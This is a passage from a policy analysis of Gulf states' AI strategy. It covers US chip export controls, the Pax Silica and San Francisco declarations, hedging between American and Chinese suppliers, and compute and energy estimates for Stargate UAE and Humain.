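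A ban on new chips would work slowly, but the Gulf could do little to avoid it. Humain could turn from Nvidia to its American rivals AMD or Qualcomm, but Silicon Canals notes that TSMC makes their advanced chips too, and American export law applies to TSMC. Trouble at a single supplier can also make the region's technology plans less certain without any decision in Washington, as a scandal at Nvidia did in November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026).

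American companies would lose much less in 2026. The first part of Stargate UAE, due that year, is a 200-megawatt cluster, equal to a little over 1% of the estimated 15 or so gigawatts of all American compute at the start of the year. A finished 5-gigawatt campus would be far harder to replace, especially if new power plants remain slow to build in the United States.

As the data centres grow, both sides would lose more from a break, but growth alone would not make their losses equal. American companies would lose more in 2030 than in 2026, and so would the Gulf, because by then more of its hospitals, ministries and oil fields would run on American models. The growth therefore only partly supports advocates of partnership who say the relationship will become more equal.

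The Gulf's best threat comes from Qatar's gas exports rather than from data centres. Qatar supplies more than a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and much of the liquefied gas that Taiwan imports to help generate its electricity, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. If Qatar stopped selling, Nvidia would eventually run short of chips, and so would every Gulf company that buys from it. Qatar would also lose the income and the trust of its Asian customers. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE could order Qatar to stop selling.

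The comparison supports CSIS's description of the relationship as "asymmetric interdependence", but the asymmetry does not make the bargain a bad one. The side that gains most from a relationship often loses most when it ends, and a Gulf ruler could reasonably prefer ten years of excellent technology that the United States could withdraw to ten years of worse technology that nobody could take away. He would, however, want a promise that the United States won't withdraw it.

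### What Pax Silica commits anyone to

The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no such promise, though it would be the obvious place for one. Its signatories only affirm, recognise, encourage and intend. In the sentence most useful to a Gulf government, they say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, without setting quantities or dates or defining a trusted partner. The declaration has no procedure for complaints and no penalty for a signatory that ignores it.

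The text calls for countries to cooperate in enforcing each country's policies to protect sensitive technology, which would include American export controls. Its passages on dumping and industrial overcapacity repeat familiar American complaints about Chinese trade, though it never names China. The wording at the launch also recalled President Trump's call for the United States to lead "a new era of international economic diplomacy", as NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* shows.

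Seven countries signed Pax Silica at its launch in December 2025. Qatar followed on January 13, 2026 and the UAE a day later, as the eighth and ninth signatories by the Hudson Institute's count. The United States had not invited Saudi Arabia to the first summit, according to Semafor's *Global powers target Gulf AI collaborations* (2025). By late November 2026, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain had not joined. But weeks before the launch, Saudi Arabia's Humain had received permission to buy as many advanced chips as the UAE's G42, so Saudi Arabia did not need to join Pax Silica to get them.

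The group has grown quickly, and by August 2026 it had 24 member countries as well as the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results so far. He describes a hub-and-spoke design in which everyone signs a general declaration and the United States then makes separate agreements with each partner. He considers this flexible. It also means that each Gulf state bargains with Washington separately. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala is one of three investors that may contribute to a proposed Pax Silica fund, alongside Japan's SoftBank and Singapore's Temasek.

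MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed another declaration in June 2026, favouring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. The San Francisco Declaration of November 15 went further on security and had only ten signatories. Qatar and the UAE were the only Gulf states among them, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The others were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

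Under the San Francisco Declaration, signatories should protect sensitive technology whose theft or transfer could give a hostile power a military, intelligence or economic advantage, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They should also protect critical infrastructure, including ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of national rules against "undue access, influence or control" and proposes five working groups, on policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs, and resilience.

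Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the agreement imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Singapore signed it and still became subject to the new American licence requirement four days later. The UAE also signed, but its licence-free access depends on a separate Commerce Department rule that the agreement does not protect.

A non-binding declaration may still have some value. Emirati and Qatari officials in the working groups would meet the Americans who write the rules and might hear of changes early. Signing also puts pressure on the signatories, since a government that has publicly promised to guard its ports and networks against hostile control will find it awkward to give a sensitive contract to a Chinese company.

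### What would show each view wrong

If the partnership view is right, a Gulf government that meets its security obligations will keep receiving chips and models. The view would be much harder to defend if Washington withheld them from such a government to gain something unrelated, such as lower oil prices. It would also be weaker if American companies responded to another Iranian attack by permanently moving their work out of the Gulf. A delay of a few months in issuing licences would be much weaker evidence against it, because American officials are often slow even with friendly countries.

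The dependency view implies that Gulf governments will give way when Washington insists on something important. If a Gulf government openly refused and kept receiving the newest chips, that would be strong evidence against this view. G42's talks about selling a majority stake to American companies could provide such a case if Abu Dhabi turned the idea down and lost nothing. A compact like the one Soliman proposes would also count as evidence, but only if, unlike earlier declarations of shared intentions, it obliged the United States to deliver and gave the Gulf states a remedy for any failure to do so.

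Saudi Arabia already comes close to being the counterexample. Since 2019, Washington has pressed Riyadh about the Chinese telecoms company Huawei's role in its mobile networks. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* reports that Huawei is still there and that the United States approved chips for the kingdom anyway, with security and reporting requirements.

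## The case that the Gulf gains power by dealing with several sides

Saudi Arabia has managed to keep both Huawei and American chips, which suggests that a Gulf state can gain influence without matching the United States or China. On this view, it can make the two compete for its business and join with other middle-sized powers that don't want to rely on a single supplier. Supporters of this view set a lower bar than the four tests do, because a country can have a good deal of influence without being independent.

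### How hedging works

A state hedges when it maintains working ties with rival powers so that it could manage if either cut it off. Al Majalla's *Could China gatecrash the US-Gulf AI wedding?* (2025) calls the Gulf's version "technological hedging". Even a Chinese model that a Gulf company hardly uses can give the company bargaining power when an American supplier sets prices or declines to share technology.

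Hedging works as long as each supplier fears losing the customer, as Washington does. Axios (2025) described the Saudi deals of November 2025 as part of a strategic effort to get the Middle East to adopt American rather than Chinese AI.

China has tolerated its Gulf customers' ties to the United States. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attacked the declaration that the UAE and Qatar had just signed as an "exclusive small circle". But Chinese companies keep investing in the UAE even though it belongs to Pax Silica.

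Hedging fails once a supplier can credibly demand to be the only one. To do that, the supplier must have a product the customer wants far more than anything a rival sells, and must be willing to lose the sale. The United States can make this demand over chips but China cannot, because a Gulf company would lose much more by giving up Nvidia than by giving up Huawei. Any ultimatum will therefore almost certainly come from the United States, and the Gulf's room for manoeuvre depends on how broad it is. American officials could insist only that Chinese companies stay away from American chips, or they could threaten to withhold the chips until Gulf governments removed Chinese companies from their phone networks and clouds.

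### Where Chinese and American technology mix

Saudi Arabia mixes suppliers most openly in cloud computing. Its communications ministry (MCIT) lists Oracle, Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud among the foreign companies operating in the kingdom. Alibaba works there through a joint venture with the Saudi Cloud Computing Company, according to Manara Magazine's *Leveraging AI as a Soft Power in the GCC*. Huawei says in *Huawei Cloud enables Saudi Arabia's path to AI leadership at LEAP 2025* (Zawya, 2025) that it has run its own group of data centres in Riyadh since September 2023.

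More Chinese companies arrived in 2026. At the LEAP technology conference, BytePlus, the business cloud arm of TikTok's parent ByteDance, agreed to build its first physical cloud infrastructure in the Middle East with the Saudi telecoms operator Mobily. *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) also reports that Tencent Cloud has a licence to serve Saudi government and financial clients. By November, Tencent was expanding in Riyadh and had doubled its active overseas customers in a year, according to *Tencent Cloud expands Riyadh infrastructure amid global AI growth* (Jambi, 2026). Saudi officials publicly welcome this expansion. One, answering a question from Chinese state media, praised a "great wave" of Chinese scientific innovation, according to *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026).

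Chinese clouds give Saudi customers an alternative to Amazon and Microsoft, but a much smaller one. BytePlus and Mobily are together investing a little over $150 million, according to Saudi MCIT. Amazon plans to spend more than $5.3 billion on its Saudi cloud, about 35 times as much, and scheduled its first data centres there to open in December 2026, a month after Microsoft's (Saudi MCIT).

The UAE's mix of cloud providers is also broader than its reputation suggests. Alibaba opened a second data centre in Dubai in October 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *Alibaba Cloud launches second data center in Dubai*. In September 2026, Alibaba said it would expand in the UAE again as part of a plan for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity worldwide by 2032. Ma (2026), in *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*, quotes a Chinese analyst who says Chinese cloud providers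 used to serve mainly Chinese businesses abroad and now compete for local customers too.

Telecom equipment is harder to replace than a cloud contract. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade supplying Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain with networks and data centres that are still running, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). A government that wanted Huawei out would have to pay for replacements and keep millions of phones connected during the work. Saudi Arabia also signed new urban development deals with partners including Huawei and ByteDance in June 2026, according to Chang's *Saudi Arabia signs construction, smart-city deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

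Chinese models have spread even more easily. Al Majalla reports that DeepSeek runs in the Dammam data centres of Aramco Digital, the oil company's technology arm. In Dubai, the company BYOND Asia agreed to use Alibaba's Qwen model for Arabic-speaking "digital humans", lifelike avatars that talk with customers. Open-weight models suit a state hedging between the United States and China, because neither government can take back a copy that a Gulf company has already downloaded.

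### Why chips are the exception

The leading Gulf AI companies buy their advanced chips from American designers, but Humain has some choice of supplier. Its first systems with AMD chips went live on August 31, 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East's *LEAP 2026 marks progress for Saudi Arabia’s AI infrastructure* (2026). A second American supplier may help Humain get a better price or earlier delivery, but not escape American export rules. Elizabeth Dent, who studies the Gulf at the Washington Institute, lists "avoiding dependence on any one foreign company" among Saudi Arabia's aims. The deals she describes come close to meeting that aim, but they leave the country dependent on the American government.

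American rules also limit Chinese cloud companies' access to American chips in the Gulf. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). Alibaba therefore needs Washington's approval to use Nvidia's latest chips in its Dubai data centres.

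Chinese companies could get round this by renting until November 19, when the United States began requiring licences for chips in data centres that provide them with "significant" compute. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip in 2023, scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Operators already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

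A Gulf state can still use Chinese technology alongside American chips. The November rule concerns Chinese customers, so it would not by itself stop a Saudi bank from running DeepSeek on Nvidia chips in a Saudi-owned data centre. The bank could also keep its records with Alibaba and connect its branches through Huawei equipment. Saudi Arabia is roughly in this position now: it buys only American chips but uses both American and Chinese suppliers for other technology. Fast Company's *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* (2025) argues that no quantity of American chips would persuade Gulf rulers to go further and break with China.

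A threat to switch to Chinese chips is much less believable than a threat to hire a Chinese cloud, mainly because China is short of chips to export, as Soliman described in late 2025. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s Middle East trip has helped strengthen AI deals in the region* (2025), an opinion piece, cited Huawei's "stalled contracts" as a sign that the Chinese offer was weakening. Beijing may also restrict its own chip exports. The threat could still work on a small scale, since Huawei would need far fewer chips to equip one ministry than a national campus, and a first sale might worry American officials more than its size warranted. For now, a Gulf government that carried out the threat would probably harm itself more than Nvidia, but the threat would become more serious if Chinese factories began producing a surplus for export.

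### G42's break with Huawei

G42's history is the best evidence against hedging. Manara Magazine notes that Huawei used to supply equipment for G42's data centres. The Biden administration called G42 a security risk, and the company publicly renounced its Chinese links in late 2023. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, Microsoft invested the next year on the condition that G42 promise to end partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and G42 got advanced Nvidia chips and OpenAI's models only after that. War on the Rocks reports that White House officials welcomed the investment for pushing G42 away from Huawei. The Abu Dhabi campus deal also required G42 to limit its dealings with Chinese companies.

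G42 gave way to Washington because it wanted American chips far more than Huawei's equipment and Washington was willing to withhold them, which is how hedging would be expected to fail. Weak political connections can't explain the result, since G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

Defenders of hedging can reply that the demand to cut Chinese links applied to one company, G42, and did not remove Chinese technology from the UAE. Alibaba opened its second Dubai data centre almost two years after G42 renounced those links. Saudi Arabia conceded less than the UAE, but in November 2025 the United States authorised as many chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain as for G42. If the United States had been determined to make either country choose sides, it would probably have done so then.

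But Saudi Arabia may have kept its Chinese suppliers only because Washington has not pressed hard enough. Alat, a Saudi state-backed company that works on semiconductors, has signalled that it would drop Chinese suppliers if necessary to keep American partners. This suggests that other Saudi companies might do the same if Washington insisted.

The two countries' treatment has also diverged since November 2025, because the UAE has an exemption from licences and Saudi companies have no equivalent. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* predicts that the Emirati rule will increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy. The difference in treatment weakens the case for hedging, because the country whose main AI company gave up Huawei received the better terms. It can't prove that siding with the United States alone brings better terms, since the UAE also had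 more money invested in American AI and a larger joint project to offer. Just Security also doubts that a rule favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel can last.

G42's concession did not end American suspicion. In November 2026, after the scandal over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America’s Next AI Security Test* argued that the company's assurances were not enough and that outsiders must be able to verify its ownership, operations and partnerships. The article, also by Dent, adds that Saudi Arabia will find it increasingly hard to show that its data centres are secure while it works with both American and Chinese companies. Hedging depends on Washington worrying more about losing Gulf customers than about losing control of its technology, and the Nvidia scandal gave American officials more reason to worry about control.

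### Partners in Europe and India

A Gulf state can also look for partners outside the US-China contest. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that middle powers can preserve "meaningful technological agency" by working together. The Gulf could contribute money and energy, France a leading model developer, and India a huge market and many engineers. Joint projects would also be harder to punish. If Washington withheld chips from a data centre that the UAE shared with France, it would hurt a European ally as well as the UAE.

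The most developed proposal is Jesse Marks's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, which the Arab Gulf States Institute published in October 2026. It starts from the problem that Saudi and Emirati data centres need paying customers, but the conditions attached to American chips limit whom they can serve. European AI companies, meanwhile, need computing power and want alternatives to American clouds. Marks suggests that Gulf investors buy into these companies, which would then rent capacity in the Gulf. The investors would gain customers and a larger stake in AI development abroad. Investing in European data centres would also give them income from places beyond the reach of Iranian missiles.

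Some of the money is already committed or promised. In June 2026 Abu Dhabi's MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the French developer Mistral AI announced plans to expand Campus AI, a data-centre venture that also includes Nvidia, to as much as 3 gigawatts across France. Mistral will have priority in using it. On September 10 the UAE announced a €40 billion investment package for Germany, with plans for about 1 gigawatt of new data centres. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that G42 has signed an agreement to install a supercomputer in India with chips from Cerebras, the American company that also works with MBZUAI.

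| Project | Who owns the hardware | Whose chips | Is US permission needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus AI in France | The venture's partners, including MGX | Nvidia's | Not for ordinary shipments to France |
| G42's supercomputer in India | Unclear; G42 is to install it | Cerebras's | Not for ordinary shipments to India |
| European companies renting in the Gulf, as AGSI proposes | Gulf companies such as G42 and Humain | Mainly Nvidia's and AMD's | Yes in Saudi Arabia; named recipients in the UAE are exempt until April 2027 |

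American companies supply the chips in every case. Gulf investors still benefit from building in France or India, because the United States does not generally require a licence for chips going to either country. An Emirati fund can help pay for a French data centre without waiting for the Commerce Department to approve each shipment. By contrast, Oman has agreed that Yamna, a company founded in Britain, will develop a data centre at Salalah, and advanced American chips for that site would need a licence.

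This freedom is incomplete, however. The limit on serving Chinese companies applies worldwide, so Campus AI could not rent large numbers of Nvidia chips to Alibaba without American permission. Washington could also add India to its list of countries that need licences, as it did with Malaysia in November. A data centre in France is subject to French law, and Mistral has priority in using it. MGX would own part of a valuable business there but could not count on the computing power in a crisis.

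AGSI's proposal has a related weakness. European companies are attractive tenants largely because they raise fewer American security concerns than Chinese ones. The Gulf would be choosing partners from among those Washington already accepts, which makes business sense but gives it only limited independence.

The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects the idea that Europe can gain leverage by tying its industry to American AI laboratories, and predicts "further capture" instead. Her objection applies more directly to the Abu Dhabi campus, where the Gulf offers American companies land and power in return for technology, than to an Emirati stake in a venture with Mistral, which supports a developer outside the United States. *Middle Powers and the Illusion of a Post-America Middle East*, an October 2026 commentary from the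 British think tank RUSI, argues that the war with Iran showed that the Gulf states' autonomy is limited and that American supremacy persists.

Cooperation on models could give the Gulf more independence than shared data centers do. Mistral already trains its own models, and Gulf money could help it train larger ones. If an agreement gave Abu Dhabi a permanent right to run and modify those models, the UAE would have an alternative to American and Chinese developers, although it would still need American chips to run them at scale. Under the announced terms of Campus AI, Mistral would get priority access to computing power, but that would not give investors rights to its models.

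## What Gulf money and energy have bought

By late November 2026, the Gulf's largest AI data centres were still under construction. Gulf governments had bought land, power, a place in the queue for chips and shares in the leading American AI companies, but they did not yet have much usable compute. This may soon change, because the first large block of capacity in Abu Dhabi appears to be nearly finished. Who gets to use that block will determine how much it helps the UAE pass the first of the four tests, having enough capacity.

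### What is running and what is only announced

| Project | Announced size | Running in late November 2026 | Owner | Operator | Main customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | 0 MW | G42 leads the consortium | G42 and US companies | US cloud companies |
| Stargate UAE, the first phase of that campus | 1 GW | 0 MW | G42 probably owns the chips; Khazna is the developer | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI |
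| Humain's sites as a whole | 1.9 GW by 2030, 6 GW by 2034 | A first group of AMD systems, since August | Humain | Humain | Saudi users and foreign tenants |
| Humain's expansion with Nvidia | Up to 84 MW | First phase due by the end of 2026 | Humain | Humain | An unnamed US company (50 MW) |
| Saudi project with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | 500 MW | No opening announced | Humain and xAI, as partners | Humain and xAI | xAI |

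Stargate UAE has missed its first deadline. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, said in December 2025 that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). On November 18, seven weeks after that quarter ended, the research group Epoch AI still put the site's running capacity at zero. Its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the first two buildings will start up in December 2026 and that the full gigawatt will follow in January 2028.

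The December date is a forecast based on little evidence. Epoch AI's newest satellite image of the site dates from November 2025, when both buildings were partly constructed. Its analysts compared them with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, and judged that the Abu Dhabi buildings were three to six months behind but going up faster. The Ajman building has been delayed by more than a year, to December 2026, so a start in early 2027 in Abu Dhabi would not be very surprising.

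The other 4 gigawatts of the campus are much less certain. Four people told Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that this capacity will probably become a network of data centres around the country instead of a single site. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

Saudi Arabia's chip orders fall far short of its plans. Humain said in November 2025 that it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia covers about 27,000, or 4.5%, with larger deployments to begin in mid-2027. Jensen Huang's departure as Nvidia's chief executive in November may slow the next orders. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Hancock that he expects Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to check more carefully where its chips end up and to announce fewer new deals.

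Both countries started from very little. According to Al Mubarak, the UAE had only a "couple of thousand" chips in December 2025. A single 200-megawatt cluster would hold many times that number.

### From megawatts to chips

Humain and Nvidia's plan calls for 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts of power, or about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would power roughly 64,000 chips.

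The calculation assumes that all 84 megawatts will serve those 27,000 chips, although "up to 84" may leave room for more chips. It also assumes that Abu Dhabi will install similar chips and that both power figures measure the same thing. But Epoch AI's 200 megawatts covers only the computing equipment, whereas Humain's 84 might include cooling.

Other evidence suggests a higher number of chips. At Soliman's rate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, the same 200 megawatts would power 100,000. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on just over 200 megawatts in December 2025.

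Of the two chip counts, 100,000 is probably the better estimate for Abu Dhabi, and 64,000 is a cautious minimum. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts to provide as much compute as 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips. With 100,000 chips, each would have to do the work of 2.5 H100s, which is about right for the GB300 chips that Nvidia is due to supply. With 64,000 chips, each would have to do the work of four.

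Either number would be enough for a serious attempt at training a frontier model. Humain's larger plans are also consistent with 3.1 kilowatts per chip, since 600,000 chips would then need about 1.9 gigawatts, its target for 2030.

### Set against the United States and China

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. The comparison below applies those shares to that total.

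| Where | Compute in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| United States, end of 2025 | About 14 million |
| China, end of 2025 | About 2 million |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW (projected for December 2026) | 253,000 |
| Stargate UAE, full 1 GW (projected for January 2028) | 2 million |

The Chinese figure fits a separate estimate by Epoch AI that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute.

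A finished Stargate UAE would thus have about as much compute as all of China had at the end of 2025, but the gigawatt will arrive two years later, when everyone else will have far more. The amount of new AI compute sold is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google, as much compute as Stargate UAE is supposed to have in 2028.

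A third pole would not have to match the United States, so China is the more useful comparison. China has only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres that were running or under construction in July 2026 (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. China makes up for its lack of very large sites with many smaller ones and its own supply of chips.

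The Gulf's share of world compute will probably remain well below China's current 10%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the combined share of all countries outside the United States, China and Europe at about 11% by the end of the decade. It counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects announced in six of those countries, including 8.5 in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. If all the projects shrink or slip to a similar degree, the two Gulf states would end up with a little under 4% of the world's compute. That is nearly double what Pai expects for the whole Gulf, but it would still leave them a distant third.

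### Capacity in the Gulf and capacity for the Gulf

Most of this compute will serve foreigners. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates activities located in a country from those carried out by its companies, and warns that neither gives the government control. Vietnam hosts four of the activities the report tracks, but Vietnamese companies are linked to only one. Switzerland hosts one, while Swiss companies are linked to nine.

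G42 will probably own the chips in Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI will use them. G42 would collect the rent and bear the risk that the chips lose value.

Two deals left Gulf companies with less than half of the computing capacity. Under the original deal of May 2025, the UAE was to import 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, and G42 would keep 20% of them for its own cloud and data centres, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. In Humain's expansion with Nvidia, the American customer takes 50 of the 84 megawatts. The other 34, or 40%, would hold about 11,000 chips, some of which may also serve foreign customers because Humain wants to sell compute abroad.

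G42's 20% would still be 100,000 chips a year, as many as OpenAI had at Abilene in December 2025, and they would need 200 to 310 megawatts. If G42 received that many every year and could use them as it liked, the UAE could reasonably claim to pass the capacity test before 2030, with enough compute to attempt a frontier model and some to spare for its government and companies. But Washington's first approval was for only 35,000 chips.

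### What cheap energy is worth

Speed matters more to the Gulf's appeal than cheap power, the usual explanation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre and ran it for ten countries. The UAE came first, with a lifetime value 3.5% higher than in the United States, mainly because developers there need about 22 months to get from project approval to running chips, compared with about 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

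Delay is expensive because the chips bring in so much revenue. By the model's estimates, a full 100-megawatt data centre takes in nearly $200 million a month. Its electricity costs roughly $70 million a year at the model's American price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so less than two weeks of revenue covers a year of power. By the same estimates, a one-year delay would cost $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million.

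On these figures, a discount on power can achieve little. A 50% rise in the electricity price costs $221 million, so if a Gulf government halved the price, the saving should be about the same. Opening three to four months earlier would be worth as much.

Heat reduces the Gulf's advantage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that cooling a data centre over its life costs $60 million more in a hot climate than in a cool country such as Finland. The effect on the grid is larger. A planned OpenAI site in Texas will have 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment, but Epoch AI estimates that it will need about 2 gigawatts in total, because of the hot summers and a cooling system that saves water but uses more power. Stargate UAE's 1 gigawatt also covers only computing equipment, so at the same ratio it would need about 1.4 gigawatts on the hottest days.

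Gulf power stations have the least to spare on hot days, when air conditioning drives up demand. Much of the region's surplus electricity exists only in the cooler months, but a data centre runs all year. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The country's four nuclear reactors at Barakah produce about that much. The UAE would therefore have to build a great deal of new supply for the campus.

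Gas is the obvious fuel for data centres, but its supply is less secure than the Gulf's reputation suggests. The UAE gets most of its electricity from gas and imports a good part of that gas from Qatar by pipeline. Saudi Arabia produces its own gas, but its power stations still burn oil that it could otherwise export. Each new gigawatt of data centres therefore uses fuel that either country could have sold or would have to buy. Gulf power still isn't expensive by world standards, but its price is low partly because the state gives up income.

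The war has probably knocked the UAE out of first place for now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a short war, with a six-month delay and modest extra costs for insurance and shipping, would leave the UAE 1.7% behind the United States. A long war would leave it 7.8% behind and sixth of the ten countries. Even the 7.8% figure may be too low, because it assumes that insurers charge 1% of construction and equipment costs a year. One quote after the fighting began was $5 million for $100 million of cover, or 5%, though prices may have fallen since.

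### American voters and the search for sites abroad

The Gulf's best argument for hosting data centres may now be that they are hard to build in the United States. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found that local opposition had risen from 49% to 61% in four months. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents oppose local data centres.

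Equipment is another obstacle. The United States imported 71% of the large power transformers it needed in 2023, and new White House restrictions on foreign grid components could lengthen the wait for equipment. AGSI concludes that American companies are looking abroad because no other option is likely to provide enough capacity soon.

The politics grew more difficult in November 2026. Days after the midterm elections, OpenAI promised to change how it builds data centres, according to *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026). Later that month, Essaid (2026) suggested in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* that uncertainty over American policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge.

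Opposition at home will push some American data centres abroad, but the Gulf has to compete for them with safer countries. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues add a year's delay to American projects, the United States drops from second place to fifth in their ranking, behind the UAE, Canada, Finland and India. None of the last three has just been under missile attack, and American companies can ship chips to all of them without a licence. The Gulf's advantage is that a government there can approve a site, find the power and put up the money all at once.

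### What the shares buy

The same governments also own stakes in the companies that rent their data centres. Gulf investors have put money into all three of the best-known independent American AI developers, but the shares have given them little formal power.

| Company | Gulf investors | Votes or a board seat | Access to technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX, since 2024 | No known seat; a non-profit foundation appoints the board | Through separate agreements, including Stargate UAE |
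| Anthropic | MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority; a Mubadala company bought shares earlier | No known seat; the Mubadala company's shares had no votes | None known beyond that of an ordinary customer |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | MGX and Humain, among others | No known seat; Musk controls most of the votes | The 500-megawatt project, which came before Humain's stake |

Microsoft got a seat on G42's board when it invested in the company, but no Gulf fund is known to have got one at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The Americans had technology that G42 could not get elsewhere, while the three developers could find other investors.

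Non-voting shares can still bring influence. In a 2025 memo to staff that Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that the implicit promise of more money in later rounds could give Gulf investors some soft power. He proposed taking their money and refusing other demands. Refusing may get harder each time for a company that needs to raise tens of billions of dollars every year or so. But a developer that listens to its investors is still far from handing over a model.

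Gulf money has been more effective when governments did the bargaining. The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times. The shares themselves carried no right to chips, so Abu Dhabi has to rely on Washington to keep its side of the bargain.

As part of the same bargain, the UAE made its largest pledge in March 2025, promising to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years in AI, chips, energy and manufacturing. That is 40% of the combined sovereign wealth that Zalayat attributes to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar. It would pay for almost 37 clusters like Stargate UAE, which Epoch AI estimates costs $37.9 billion, including chips. A sum that large probably has to include borrowing, spending by private companies and investments that Emirati funds would have made anyway. The pledge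 gives the UAE no voting rights, and its value is political and lasts only as long as American officials think the money is coming.

In November 2026 OpenAI became a bigger supplier to Abu Dhabi while seeking new capital. It signed four agreements there, ranging from government permits to Mubadala's investments (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). One is with G42 and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI would "transform the economics of the energy world". At the same time, funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

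Abu Dhabi is OpenAI's landlord, customer and shareholder, and may soon own a larger stake. These roles should give it more influence than its shares alone, since OpenAI would not want to upset a government it depends on in three ways. They also make Abu Dhabi more dependent on OpenAI, because its permits office, main sovereign fund and oil company would all be using technology from one American supplier.

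### How much the funds can still afford

The war has made Gulf money less certain just as the bills are growing. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for most Gulf oil, probably wouldn't stop the worldwide growth of AI compute but could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A blocked strait raises the price of oil but cuts how much Gulf producers can sell. Saudi Arabia can send much of its oil by pipeline to the Red Sea, and the UAE can send some to Fujairah, outside the strait, although the war disrupted that port too. Kuwait and Qatar have no oil export route that bypasses the strait.

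Saudi Arabia was already short of spare cash, which is why Humain sought outside investors. Abu Dhabi has far more wealth per citizen and a smaller budget to fund from oil. The talks over OpenAI's new funding round suggest that the region's funds can still invest large sums, though the talks may not produce a deal.

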